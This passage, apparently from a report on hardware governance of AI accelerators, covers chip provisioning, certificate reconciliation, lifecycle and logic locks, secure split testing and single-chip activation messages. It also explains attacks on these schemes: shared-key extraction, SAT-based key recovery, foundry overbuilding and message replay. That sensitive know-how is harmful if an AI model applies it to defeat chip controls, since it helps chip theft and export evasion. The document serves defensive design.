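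The product company burns its trust anchor into one sample chip in its own laboratory. The sample derives the private key, keeps it on the chip and outputs the matching public key, which the company stores.

At the contractor's factory, the steps are:

1. The contractor burns the same trust anchor into each production chip. Each chip therefore derives the same private key as the sample.
2. The chip checks the product company's full public key against the trust anchor, then uses that key to verify the signature on the provisioning software.
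3. The provisioning software opens a secure connection to the product company's server, which sends a challenge.
4. The chip signs the challenge together with its unique identifier.
5. The server verifies the signature with the public key from the sample chip. It refuses to continue if the identifier is already in its log or if it has reached the maximum number of chips.
6. The server sends the confidential software over the secure connection.

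If the contractor burns in its own trust anchor so that the chip will run the contractor's software, the chip derives a different private key and its signature fails in step 5. The contractor cannot use one trust anchor to pass the server's check and another to load software, because the chip uses the same stored value to derive its key and to verify software.

The product company never needs the chips' private key, so a thief who breaks into its server finds only a public key for authenticating chips. In OpenTitan's scheme, the appliance must be able to compute *a*, and a thief who extracted what it uses to compute *a* could imitate a chip.

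The patent's main weakness is that all the chips for one product share a private key. An attacker who extracts it from a single chip can sign challenges with any number of invented identifiers, because the log blocks only repeated ones. The maximum count limits the loss. If the server allows 8,000 chips and an attacker uses up 30 places, the server will refuse the last 30 genuine chips. The product company will notice this, but by then the attacker will already have the confidential software.

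Hartley and colleagues suggest having different parties supply the three built-in secrets so that nobody has more than one. That would be difficult at an outside foundry, which receives the logic gates and the read-only memory in the same layout. A foundry that also burned the fuse secret would know all three. Because the trust anchor is public, the foundry could then calculate the private key for every product. The patent suits a product company that trusts its chip supplier but not its assembler, and is not enough for an accelerator designer worried about its foundry.

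In a later Google patent, *Secure Provisioning with Hardware Verification*, Stratan and Spangler (2025) warn that an employee or business partner might find a secret of this kind in the design files. They propose dividing the data for each chip into fragments. Before sending a fragment, the server sends the chip a seed value that selects part of the chip's circuitry. The chip replies with data that depends on the structure or state of that part, and the server sends the encrypted fragment only if the reply is correct. The chip needs all the fragments to reconstruct the data.

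The server can also hide a failed check and continue with altered data, so an attacker does not learn which attempt failed. If different companies handle successive fragments, a later company's transfer can reveal what an earlier one did.

The idea would remove the shared secret, but a patent does not establish how well the checks work. Someone with the complete design might try to calculate the right replies on an ordinary computer. A chip might also contain a hidden circuit that leaves all the tested parts unchanged. A maker would need to test the idea against both attacks before relying on it to exclude a dishonest foundry.

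### What companies already use

OpenTitan chips have shipped in commercial Chromebooks since March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Nuvoton makes the chips. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* names the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version as the first models.

Google expected to deploy the chips in its own data centres later in 2026. In August, lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, listed Chromebooks and server processors as commercial uses in *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). The announcement did not mention Google's data centres. The server version, Darjeeling, is a block that designers build into a larger chip, so it is a closer model for an AI accelerator than the separate chip in a Chromebook.

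Independent researchers have tested the Chromebook design. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attacking production chips with lasers to induce errors, and with side-channel measurements to look for traces of secrets in the chips' physical behaviour. The work led to several hardening measures, according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC Joins OpenTitan Coalition as an Official Security Testing Partner* (2026). But the tests were on finished chips, and Google's announcement does not describe what happens at Nuvoton's factory. The shipments therefore show that a company can manufacture the design in volume, but not that the published personalisation procedure resists a dishonest test house.

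Several companies sell provisioning as a service and publish little about their protocols. Rambus' *CryptoManager Provisioning* describes a system much like OpenTitan's. A control centre, working with an offline root authority, sends keys to tamper-resistant servers in factories. The servers pass the keys to the existing test equipment and return secure production logs. Rambus claims that the system secures more than two billion devices a year, including at untrusted third-party sites, and that the keys can be "guaranteed secure" because only the chip company knows them. A buyer would still need to know how the factory server authenticates a chip that has no key yet, because encryption between the control centre and the server does not authenticate the chip.

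NXP largely avoids the untrusted factory. It injects keys at its own manufacturing sites, in an environment it describes as certified, and claims to have done so for more than 35 billion parts across over 500 product types. If these figures are accurate, key injection can work at a scale far beyond the AI chip industry, but they are not evidence that it is safe at a contractor's site. An accelerator designer without factories could copy NXP's approach only by setting up its own secure site for the final provisioning step. That may be affordable for AI accelerators, since each one costs far more than a typical NXP part and there are far fewer of them.

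### Counting chips against certificates

A provisioning scheme also needs to keep track of how many identities it has issued. Consider an invented production run with these records:

| Record | Count | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dies logged at wafer test | 10,000 | |
| Packaged chips | 8,000 | 2,000 dies that should be scrap |
| Chips recorded as personalised | 7,900 | 100 packaged chips that should have failed |
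| Certificates in the registry | 7,930 | 30 more certificates than finished chips |

The 2,000 missing dies and 100 missing chips need matching scrap records to rule out secret sales. The 30 surplus certificates are more urgent because each might belong to a key that an attacker holds.

A surplus of certificates over chips can have innocent explanations. In OpenTitan's injection sequence, the appliance creates the certificate before the chip reports that installation has succeeded. If a cable fails between those steps, the tester may try again and receive another certificate. A chip may also receive a certificate and then fail its last test. Caliptra chips can have two certificates each, one for a conventional signature method and one for a method meant to resist quantum computers. The maker should therefore count each certificate type separately and match every certificate to a chip identifier.

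Suppose the matching accounts for 7,900 certificates and sorts the remaining 30 like this:

| What the identifier shows | Certificates | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip already has a certificate | 12 | A retry, or an outside key certified under the chip's identifier | Have the chip sign a nonce, then revoke the certificate that does not match |
| The factory recorded the packaged chip as failed | 13 | A late failure, or a working chip that someone kept | Revoke the certificates, find the chips and destroy them |
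| The factory recorded the die as scrap before packaging | 4 | A scrap die that someone packaged, or an outside key using its identifier | Revoke the certificates and trace the dies |
| The identifier is not in the wafer log | 1 | A missing log entry, an overbuilt chip or an invented identifier | Revoke the certificate and investigate how the HSM came to sign it |

The 12 duplicates need different treatment in OpenTitan's two variants. With injection, a retry may give the chip new secrets, so two certificates with different public keys can have a harmless explanation. With self-generation, the chip has already locked its secrets, so a retry with the same firmware should produce the same public key. A different key would suggest that someone had certified a key from outside the chip.

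The maker should suspend all 30 certificates as soon as it finds the mismatch, stop the appliance from issuing more, and preserve the logs from the tester, the appliance and the HSM. It should also hold back the chips from that production run. If the maker finds even one certificate for an outside key, someone has probably obtained the authentication key or compromised the appliance. The maker should then check the other 7,929 certificates too, because the attacker may have taken more identities in ways that the count did not reveal.

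The HSM could have prevented much of this by signing only for identifiers on the list of packaged chips, and only once for each unless the maker approved a retry. Capping the total number of certificates would not have helped. A cap of 8,000, the number of packaged chips, would have allowed all 30 surplus certificates and another 70.

Matching totals do not rule out theft either. An attacker with the authentication key could replace a genuine chip's public key with their own, and the number of certificates would still equal the number of chips. The chip would detect that its identity key did not match the certificate, but it would report the failure through the tester, which a dishonest test house could program to record a pass. Another company therefore needs to repeat the check on different equipment.

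If 30 of the 7,900 finished chips had someone else's key in their certificates, a random sample of 300 would have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 750. Server assemblers already test every accelerator they install, so they could also have each one sign a nonce and check the signature against the registry, which would find all 30.

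## Building chips that do nothing until they are unlocked

An overbuilt accelerator has no certificate, but its owner can still train a model on it without ever requesting an attestation. To make surplus and stolen chips worthless, the maker has to ship inert chips, which don't perform their main function until they receive a valid unlocking value or message. A lifecycle lock disables a chip while it moves between factories. A functional lock makes the chip compute wrong results until it has the right key, and a feature lock lets it work but limits its performance.

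### Lifecycle locks

OpenTitan and Caliptra chips record their stage of manufacture, called the lifecycle state, in fuses. As Trippel, Munjal and colleagues explain in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, Caliptra's controller is based on OpenTitan's and stores the state as a 48-byte counter that can only increase, so a chip never returns to an earlier state. To move a chip forward, the tester sends a request through a debug port. Some steps also need a token, a value that works like a password. The states below come from OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* and the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide:

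| State | What the chip does | How it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing except wait for a token | Raw-unlock token, the same for every chip |
| Test-unlocked | Runs code, with debug and test ports open | No token to become test-locked; an exit token to leave testing |
| Test-locked | Nothing except wait for a token | Test-unlock token |
| Manufacturing (Caliptra only) | Accepts its device secret, with the test ports closed | A further token to enter production |
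| Production | Runs code, with test ports closed | Repair token |
| Repair | Reopens the debug and test ports | To scrap only |
| Scrap | Nothing | No way out |

Every chip leaves the foundry in the raw state. The wafer tester unlocks it, tests it and writes the tokens for later stages. The tester can then put the chip in the test-locked state before it ships to the packaging house, which needs another token to unlock it. Caliptra has seven separate 128-bit tokens for unlocking chips from this state. Both designs install the chip's root secrets only after testing is over, so the ports that are open during testing cannot expose them.

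OpenTitan's documentation is inconsistent about moving a test-locked chip straight to production. The text allows it, but the token table lists the exit token only for test-unlocked chips. An implementer has to decide whether to allow this transition and which token should protect it.

Neither design requires a token to scrap a chip. A tester can therefore permanently disable a defective die electrically as well as record it as scrap. An OpenTitan chip's state stays readable afterwards, so an auditor can check that it was scrapped. However, anyone who can reach the lifecycle port can also destroy a good chip.

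The repair state reopens ports that an owner might use to bypass a licence check. OpenTitan requires a different repair token for every chip and erases the owner's stored data first. It also derives keys partly from the lifecycle state, so a chip under repair cannot reproduce its production keys. This protects the chip's identity, but the chip can still compute. To prevent that, a maker could keep the compute units off in the repair state, or use OpenTitan's alternative production state, which never allows repair. Caliptra lets the holder of an authorised key reopen debugging on production chips. OpenTitan excludes this as too dangerous, because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it.

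### Shared and copied tokens

The raw-unlock token is the weakest because the same token unlocks every chip. In Caliptra it is a constant in the netlist, the list of gates and connections from which the layout is made, so the foundry receives it. Storing only a hash in the circuit would hide the token from the foundry, but the wafer tester would still have to send the token to each chip. An insider at wafer test could then unlock an overbuilt die, write their own tokens into its blank fuses and advance it to the production state.

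OpenTitan lets the maker choose whether the later test tokens are shared or unique to each chip. If all chips share them, one leak lets a thief unlock every stolen chip. If they are unique, the thief needs the list of tokens for the stolen shipment. An insider at the first test house could still sell that list, because OpenTitan's tester handles the tokens in cleartext. Guessing a 128-bit token is not a realistic threat, since it would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average at a billion tries a second.

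Storing a hash of each token on the chip could close most of this gap. The maker would give the first tester only the hashes and send each token to the next factory once the chips had arrived. If the first tester wrote hashes of its own tokens instead, the genuine tokens would fail at the next factory and reveal the switch.

A lifecycle lock disables only the circuits connected to it. CHIPS Alliance's table of lifecycle states covers debug and test access, so an accelerator designer must also keep the compute units off in the locked states.

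### Active metering

If the lifecycle controller turns on the compute units through one enable signal, a foundry could wire that signal permanently on. The designer might find the change in the delivered parts if the foundry made it in every chip. To change only surplus chips, the foundry would need altered masks, the templates that print the circuit onto the wafer. A functional lock is meant to make this attack harder by spreading the lock through the circuit.

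Alkabani and Koushanfar (2007), in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*, lock the chip's control logic. This logic is a finite state machine, a circuit that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its inputs. It stores its state in *k* one-bit memory cells called flip-flops, which can hold 2^*k* patterns. If the working design uses only *m* of them, the designer can turn the unused patterns into extra, non-working states. Unlocking then works like this:

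1. At power-on, a physical unclonable function (PUF) sets the flip-flops to a chip-specific pattern, which almost always falls among the extra states.
2. The foundry reads the pattern and sends it to the designer.
3. The designer knows which inputs lead from each state to the next, so can calculate a sequence that takes this chip to its normal starting state.
4. The foundry stores the sequence in the chip for use at each power-on.

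With 100 working states and 30 flip-flops, the chance that a chip starts up already unlocked is below one in ten million. But 30 bits are too few to give a million accelerators different keys. On average, about 470 pairs of chips would start in the same state, and one key would unlock both chips in a pair. With 64 bits, even one such pair is very unlikely. Alkabani and Koushanfar tested versions with 12, 15 and 18 added bits, and 18 bits allow only 262,144 patterns.

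Some of the extra states are "black holes" with no way out, so an attacker who tries random inputs is likely to get stuck. The designer can also add a route from the working states to a black hole in order to disable a chip remotely.

Alkabani and Koushanfar consider nine attacks, including copying an unlocked chip's starting pattern into other chips so that they accept the same key. They counter this attack by making parts of the state machine depend on each chip's manufacturing variation. Their main assumption is that a foundry that has the full gate-level design still cannot work out the map of states in a reasonable time. A foundry that made altered masks for its surplus chips could avoid having to work out the map by giving them all the starting pattern of a chip whose key it already had.

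### Key gates and EPIC

*EPIC* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) introduced what is now called logic locking, in which the designer inserts extra gates throughout the circuit. Each of these key gates takes one bit of a key as input, and a wrong bit inverts the signal passing through the gate.

Take a small circuit that outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1, or if *c* is 1. The designer adds an XOR gate controlled by key bit *k*₁ and an XNOR gate controlled by *k*₂. (XNOR is the opposite of XOR and gives 1 where two bits match.)

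output = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) OR (*c* XNOR *k*₂)

The XOR gate leaves its signal unchanged when *k*₁ is 0, and the XNOR gate does so when *k*₂ is 1, so the correct key is 01.

| Inputs *a*, *b*, *c* | Key 01 (correct) | Key 00 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every chip made from one layout has the same correct gate key, so a foundry that received this key unencrypted could unlock any number of them. EPIC therefore has each chip generate its own key pair, and the designer encrypts the gate key separately for each chip. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) attributes the protection against overbuilding to this chip-specific key. The scheme assumes that nobody can read the gate key by opening an unlocked chip and imaging its memory.

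### How well logic locking has held up

*Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) showed that an attacker with the locked netlist and a working chip could often calculate the gate key. The attacker uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to find an input for which some of the remaining keys give different outputs. The attacker then feeds that input to the working chip and discards every key that gives a different output from the chip's. The attacker repeats these steps until all the remaining keys behave identically.

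In the small circuit above, the input 0, 0, 0 eliminates all three wrong keys at once. Even a long key can be found after relatively few inputs, so its length is a poor measure of its security. According to the team's blog post, *host 2015 paper and code online*, the method fully recovered many circuits, including ones locked with the best insertion method of the time. It succeeded even in some cases where the locks could add up to 50 per cent to the chip's area.

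A foundry that knew an EPIC chip's gate key could make new masks with the correct key values built in. The resulting chips would not need the designer's message, which the foundry could not forge just by knowing the gate key.

*Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* points out that a foundry may not have a working chip during the first production run, or when the chips are for a government. This offers little protection for a commercial accelerator, because the foundry can buy one as soon as it goes on sale.

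One response, SARLock, made each wrong key fail on very few inputs, so that each of an attacker's tests eliminated very few keys. *Double DIP* (Shen and Zhou, 2017) presented an attack that defeated such locks. Even without that attack, SARLock would suit AI accelerators poorly, because a chip with a wrong key would make arithmetic errors only very rarely and may still be good enough to train a model.

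More recent attacks don't need a working chip, as Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*. In the small circuit, a foundry could read the key from the gate types, since an XOR gate means a key bit of 0 and an XNOR gate means 1. Design software can rearrange the gates to hide this pattern, but it does so predictably enough for machine-learning programs to recover key bits. Another program, MuxLink, targets locks that hide the right connection among false ones and has reached 100 per cent accuracy on some of them. Karn and colleagues conclude that researchers have challenged most logic-locking schemes.

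Their alternative is to encrypt the circuit itself. They rebuild it from two gate types, write the gates as a string of 0s and 1s, encrypt the string and construct a scrambled circuit from the result. A second circuit corrects the output:

scrambled output XOR correcting output = original output

The key determines whether each of the two outputs enters this calculation unchanged or inverted. The equation implies that a wrong key can only invert bits of the final output. Someone with a working chip could therefore compare its output for a single input with the output under a wrong key and see which bits to flip. Karn and colleagues designed and tested the method against attackers without a working chip, so their results don't show that it would protect an accelerator on general sale.

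*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports attacks on chip locks, each run for up to three days on a server with 32 processing units. Existing attacks easily broke recent locks that did not use cryptographic algorithms. The standard attacks failed against SOHNI, a scheme built on a lightweight cipher. This supports using established ciphers, but a foundry that hopes to sell surplus accelerators can spend far longer than three days on an attack.

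Logic locking also does not prevent all sabotage. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a trojan that does not depend on the circuit's function can still damage performance or reliability. Given this evidence, a maker could use logic locking to make overbuilding harder but should not rely on it alone.

### Testing a chip without unlocking it

A factory has to test chips before anyone pays to activate them, but a tester who receives the keys can report some working chips as faulty and keep them. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, identify this as a flaw in earlier schemes, including active metering. The designer usually relies on the foundry's report of the yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a foundry makes 12,500 chips and receives a key for each one. If 10,000 work but it reports only 9,000, it can sell the other 1,000. The designer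 sees a yield of 72 per cent instead of 80 and may not suspect anything.

The simplest solution is to test the chips while they are locked. The designer calculates how a working locked chip should respond and gives those responses to the tester. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes a flow in which the chips are also packaged while locked, then go back to the design house for activation. This keeps the keys away from the contractors, but the designer needs a secure site that can handle every chip. A fault that appears only after unlocking would also waste the costly memory already packaged with an accelerator's die.

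Secure Split-Test, which Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013) introduced in *Secure Split-Test for Preventing IC Piracy by Untrusted Foundry and Assembly*, has the contractor run the tests while the designer judges the results. In the original version, the contractor had to wait for a separate test key for each die. Rahman and colleagues replaced this with a process that handles chips in batches:

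1. Each chip generates a random number, stores it permanently and outputs a copy encrypted with the designer's public key. Part of the number locks the chip's function, and part scrambles its test results.
2. The foundry runs the tests. It sends the designer each chip's identifier, encrypted number and a short digest of its scrambled results.
3. The designer decrypts the numbers, calculates the digest that each healthy chip should produce and tells the foundry which dies passed.
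4. The packaging house packages those dies. The designer sends it a new random number that changes the scrambling, so it cannot reuse the foundry's results instead of testing again.
5. The packaging house sends back the new results. The designer returns an unlocking key for each chip that passes, up to the number ordered.

The unlocking key depends on two parts of the chip's random number, *T*₁ and *T*₂. In the basic design, each key gate combines a signal *w* with one bit from each part and one bit of a stored value *F*:

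gate output = *w* XOR *T*₁ XOR *T*₂ XOR *F*

The gate leaves *w* unchanged only when *F* = *T*₁ XOR *T*₂. If *T*₁ is 1011 and *T*₂ is 0110, the unlocking key is 1101. The tester learns this key but not *T*₁ or *T*₂. A chip with different random values needs a different key.

A foundry now gains nothing by pretending that good chips have failed, because failed chips never receive keys. It also cannot skip the tests and guess the results. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the circuitry would add between 0.02 and 1.6 per cent to the area of a ten-million-gate chip, depending on how thoroughly it scrambles the results.

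Their evidence for security is weaker. They simulated 40 chips for each of two benchmark circuits and found that, with suitable settings, scrambling changed about half the output bits. This is necessary for good scrambling but not sufficient, since flipping every second bit would also change half of them and would be easy to undo. The method fails if the foundry can predict the chips' random numbers, because it could then calculate the keys itself. The key gates are also the same kind that Subramanyan and colleagues attacked a year later.

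*An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended split testing to protect both the chip designer and the companies that license parts of the design to it. In either version, a packaging house could still unlock a chip, report it lost and sell it. The designer can prevent this by withholding the keys until the chips reach the customer.

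### Feature locks

A feature lock might limit an accelerator's speed or switch off its links to other chips. In *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*, Alkabani and Koushanfar propose a separate lock for each licensed block on a chip, so that the block's owner can enable or disable it remotely. Intel On Demand uses the same commercial idea to sell processor features to customers who have already bought the chip.

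This kind of lock reduces a stolen chip's value but does not eliminate it. If locked accelerators ran at 10 per cent of full speed, 2,400 of them could do no more work than 240 unlocked ones. Buyers might still want them, especially for tasks that are easy to split across many slow chips.

### Matching the lock to the threat

| Lock | Does it stop overproduction? | Does it stop theft in transit? |
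|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle lock with shared tokens | No | Only if the thief has no token |
| Lifecycle lock with a token for each chip | No, because a tester can set up surplus chips with its own tokens | Yes, if no insider has kept the tokens |
| Functional lock, with keys given to the tester | No | Only before the tester unlocks the chips |
| Functional lock, with the designer judging the tests | Yes, unless the foundry breaks or removes the lock | Yes, until someone unlocks the chips |
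| Feature lock | No | No, but it makes stolen chips less valuable |

An accelerator maker could combine a lifecycle lock for transport with a functional lock that only the designer can open, and send the unlocking keys after delivery. This would protect the chips for most of the journey from the foundry to the data centre. It would not have stopped the smuggler in Malaysia, because permanently unlocked chips would have stayed unlocked when they reached China.

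## Writing an activation message that works on one chip only

If a designer sends unlocking keys after delivery, the buyer handles them and could pass copies to someone with stolen chips, so an activation message has to be useless to that person. Most activation messages don't need to be secret, because a copy should fail on every other chip and should also fail if it is reused on the intended chip.

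### The fields of the message

OpenTitan and Caliptra chips already accept messages of this kind for other purposes. An OpenTitan chip checks a signed message before it changes owner, and a Caliptra chip checks one before it reopens its debug ports. An accelerator could use a similar layout:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Message type and version | 4 | Distinguishes an activation from, for example, a repair request |
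| Issuer's key identifier | 4 | Tells the chip which stored public key to use |
| Device identifier | 32 | Names the chip |
| Function | 4 | Names what to unlock, such as the compute units |
| Amount | 8 | Gives the running time in seconds, or a code for permanent use |
| Nonce or counter | 32 | Lets the chip reject old messages |
| Signature | 96 | Covers all the fields above |

The fields have fixed lengths because the signature covers a single string of bytes. If lengths could vary, function 1 with amount 23 and function 12 with amount 3 might both become the string 123, and a signature on one would be valid for the other.

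The signature should cover the message type. In OpenTitan's draft ownership protocol, the signature on an unlock request does not cover the message header, but OpenTitan avoids confusion between unlock and activate requests by giving each its own key. An issuer that signs several kinds of message with one key does not have that protection.

The activation message should include the chip's full device identifier. OpenTitan's ownership messages identify a chip only by a 64-bit device number, which is part of its 256-bit identifier. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip's maker assigns that number, so two makers could choose the same one. This would matter to a regulator that activated chips from several companies.

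Running time is a safer measure of duration than a calendar date, because the chip can count its own powered-on seconds, while the owner controls the server's clock.

The layout comes to 180 bytes. Quantum-resistant signatures would make it much longer. The debug-unlock token that CHIPS Alliance specifies for Caliptra is 7,500 bytes, of which the quantum-resistant public key and signature take up 7,220.

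### The chip's checks

The chip works through the message in this order:

| Check | What happens if the chip leaves it out |
|---|---|
| 1. The length and version are valid | The chip may read fields from the wrong places or write past the end of its memory |
| 2. The key identifier names a stored key with authority over this function | An attacker can supply their own key, or use a key meant for a minor feature to unlock the compute units |
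| 3. The signature is valid for every field | Anyone can write a message or increase the amount in a real one |
| 4. The device identifier matches the chip's own | One message may unlock many chips |
| 5. The nonce matches, or the counter is higher than the last one | The owner can use one message repeatedly and gain more running time each time |
| 6. The function and amount are within fixed limits | A mistake by the issuer can grant unlimited use |
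| 7. The chip has recorded the message as used | The owner can cut the power after the chip unlocks and then use the message again |

If the chip records the message as used in the seventh check but loses power before adding the running time, the owner loses the running time it paid for. The chip should save both changes in one write that either succeeds completely or has no effect. OpenTitan keeps its ownership state and its nonce in the same boot record, which makes such a write possible.

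The order of the first six checks affects what an attacker can learn from error codes, but not which messages succeed, as long as the chip changes nothing until all six have passed. The code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* checks the signature, then the nonce, then the device number, and returns a different error for each, so only someone with a properly signed message can reach the nonce error.

Caliptra assigns a public key to each access level, which partly replaces a signed field naming the function. The debugger requests one of the levels, of which there are eight by default, and the chip looks up the public-key hash for that level. According to CHIPS Alliance, the signature covers the chip's challenge, which contains the device identifier and a nonce but not the level. If an attacker changed the level, the chip would look for a different key and reject the message, unless the two levels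 shared a key. An accelerator that used one governance key for every function would have to include the function in the signed data.

### An example with two chips

Suppose chip A has identifier A1 and is waiting for a message with nonce 7C41. Chip B has identifier B2 and nonce 19E8. (Real values would be much longer.) The issuer signs a message that contains identifier A1 and nonce 7C41 and allows 2,592,000 seconds (30 days) of computing.

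| Attempt | Result | Chip's nonce afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A receives the message | It passes every check, and A adds 30 days | D052 |
| Chip B receives a copy | The signature is valid, but the identifier is wrong, so B rejects it | 19E8 |
| Someone changes the identifier to B2 and the nonce to 19E8, then sends the message to chip B | The signature no longer matches, so B rejects it | 19E8 |
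| Chip A receives a second copy | The nonce is 7C41 and A now expects D052, so A rejects it | D052 |

Chip B would have rejected the unaltered copy even without checking the identifier, because the nonce in the copy didn't match its own. The identifier check is still necessary because a faulty random number generator might give many chips the same nonce when they first start.

Suppose chips A and B each keep a counter, and both last accepted message 6. Once A accepts message 7, it will reject a second copy because the next message's number must be greater than 7. But only the identifier check would stop B from accepting A's message 7.

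### Three ways to bind a message to a chip

In the example, the signature covers the chip's identifier, which binds the message to that chip. If the signing key is in an HSM, someone who steals the issuer's list of chips cannot activate any of them.

A surplus chip with A1 written into it could accept the same counter-based activation message as chip A. Random nonces would prevent this, but the surplus chip could submit its own nonce and request a separate message, so the issuer still has to require an attestation before sending one.

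The issuer can instead authenticate the message with a symmetric key that it shares with one chip:

tag = MAC(*k*_A, message)

Chip B has a different key, so it calculates a different tag and rejects the message. A surplus chip that has A's identifier but not its key rejects it too. The tag needs only about 32 bytes, and the checking circuit can be simpler than one for signatures. But the issuer needs a secret for every chip. It could avoid a large database by deriving each key from one master key *K*, with *k*_A = HMAC(*K*, A1). However, anyone who extracted *K* could then activate every chip, and the chips could no longer generate their own keys.

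If the issuer encrypts the message to the chip's public key, only that chip can read it. This is useful when the message carries a secret, such as the gate key for a logic-locked circuit. eSIM profiles and trusted platform modules use related methods. The issuer must also sign the message to prove who wrote it, because anyone can encrypt to a public key. The chip needs a key that can decrypt. If its identity key can only make signatures, the chip can generate a separate key pair for encryption and sign the public half with its identity key.

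| Method | What the issuer needs | What the chip needs | What a thief can do with the issuer's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the identifier | A signing key and a list of identifiers | The issuer's public key and a locked identifier | See which chips exist |
| Authenticate with a symmetric key | Every chip's key, or a master key | Its own secret key | Activate every chip whose key is in the database |
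| Encrypt to the chip and sign | A signing key and every chip's certified public key | The issuer's public key and its own private key | See which chips exist |

If an accelerator can already attest to its identity, its activation message should normally use a signed identifier and encrypt only secrets. The issuer then has no chip secrets to protect, and the attestation deals with duplicate identifiers.

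### Nonces and counters

A nonce requires a message in each direction. The chip generates a random value and sends it to the issuer, then accepts only a message that contains the value and is signed by the issuer. Caliptra generates a new 48-byte nonce for each debug request. OpenTitan keeps a 64-bit nonce across restarts and replaces it after each successful ownership request.

The chip should replace its stored nonce automatically. Silicon Labs' *Debug Lock and Unlock Process* also describes a stored nonce, but presents replacing it as a step to take after a debugging session. An accelerator's owner would have no reason to take that step if the old activation message still worked.

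A chip with a counter stores the highest message number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number is not higher. The issuer can prepare messages without first receiving anything from the chip. OpenTitan has an update mode like this, in which the chip accepts a new configuration only if the same owner has signed it and its version number is higher.

| | Nonce kept only while powered | Stored nonce | Counter |
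|---|---|---|---|
| Does an unused message survive a power loss? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the issuer deliver it offline? | Only if the chip stays on | Yes, once someone has read out the nonce | Yes, without reading anything from the chip |
| How many messages can the owner hoard? | One, until the power goes off | One | As many as the issuer has signed |
| What must the chip remember without power? | Nothing | The current nonce | The highest number accepted |

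Hoarding activation messages matters most for smuggled chips. Suppose an issuer sends a data centre 12 monthly messages numbered 1 to 12, and the data centre sells the chip after two months. The new owner can use the other ten, and the issuer cannot cancel them without reaching the chip. If the chip used a stored nonce instead of a counter, the new owner would get at most one extra month. The issuer could also send counter-based messages one at a time, but would lose much of the benefit of offline delivery.

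Counters can also get stuck. If the issuer mistakenly signs the highest possible number, the chip will reject every later message. In OpenTitan's SelfVersion mode, the owner can recover by using a nonce-based unlock to install a configuration with a lower version number. An accelerator could likewise use a counter for routine renewals and a nonce for recovery.

Either record must be in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. If it were in a separate flash chip, the owner could copy the contents, use a message, restore the old contents and use the message again. A counter made of fuses avoids this but runs out. At one fuse per message, daily renewal for five years would use 1,826 fuses, and monthly renewal would use 60. A stored 64-bit nonce would need 64 new fuses each time. To save fuses, the chip could calculate its nonce as HMAC(*s*, *c*), where *s* is a secret and *c* is the value of a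 fuse counter, and burn one fuse after each successful activation.

### Permanent activation and activation at every start

For permanent activation, the chip needs only one message. Storing the whole message and verifying its signature at every start is safer than burning a single fuse to show that the chip is unlocked, because anyone who found a way to burn that fuse would not need a message. With a stored message, the chip must skip the freshness check once it has accepted the message, and rely on the signature and identifier.

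Replaying a permanent activation message on the same chip does no harm while the chip is unlocked. But if the issuer can later lock the chip again, replaying the old message must not unlock it, so even a permanent activation needs a nonce or counter when the chip first accepts it.

A chip that needs activation at every start doesn't have to keep its permission when the power goes off, so it needs no rewritable memory to store it. At each power-on, the chip generates a new nonce, sends it to the issuer and waits for an activation message. Saving old activation messages is useless because they don't match the new nonce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Petrie that puts many small licence-checking blocks on a chip, each with access to stored public keys and random nonces.

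Chips that need a new activation message at each start depend on the issuer. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would need 10,000 messages before it could resume work. At 1,000 signatures a second, the signing would take ten seconds, but none of the accelerators would run if the issuer's service or the network connection was down. A local server with an HSM could reduce that risk, but it would put a powerful signing key in the owner's building. Activation at start also doesn't restrict an owner who never turns the chip off, so metered licences limit the amount of use as well.

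### Intel On Demand

Intel sold this kind of activation as Intel On Demand, which unlocked functions already present in some Xeon server processors, including accelerators for encryption, compression and database work. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* lists it as a feature of the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors.

Each processor has a Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), which serves as its device identifier. Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024) and the Linux kernel (2022) documentation describe the process from the customer's side and the processor's side:

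1. The customer buys a feature and receives an authorisation code by email.
2. The customer enters the code, the server's serial number and the PPIN on Lenovo's website, which generates an activation key file for that processor.
3. The server's management software loads the file.
4. The processor stores an authentication key certificate, which identifies the key for checking licences.
5. The processor uses that certificate to check the capability activation payload, which is the licence itself.
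6. The customer turns the server off and on again to activate the feature.

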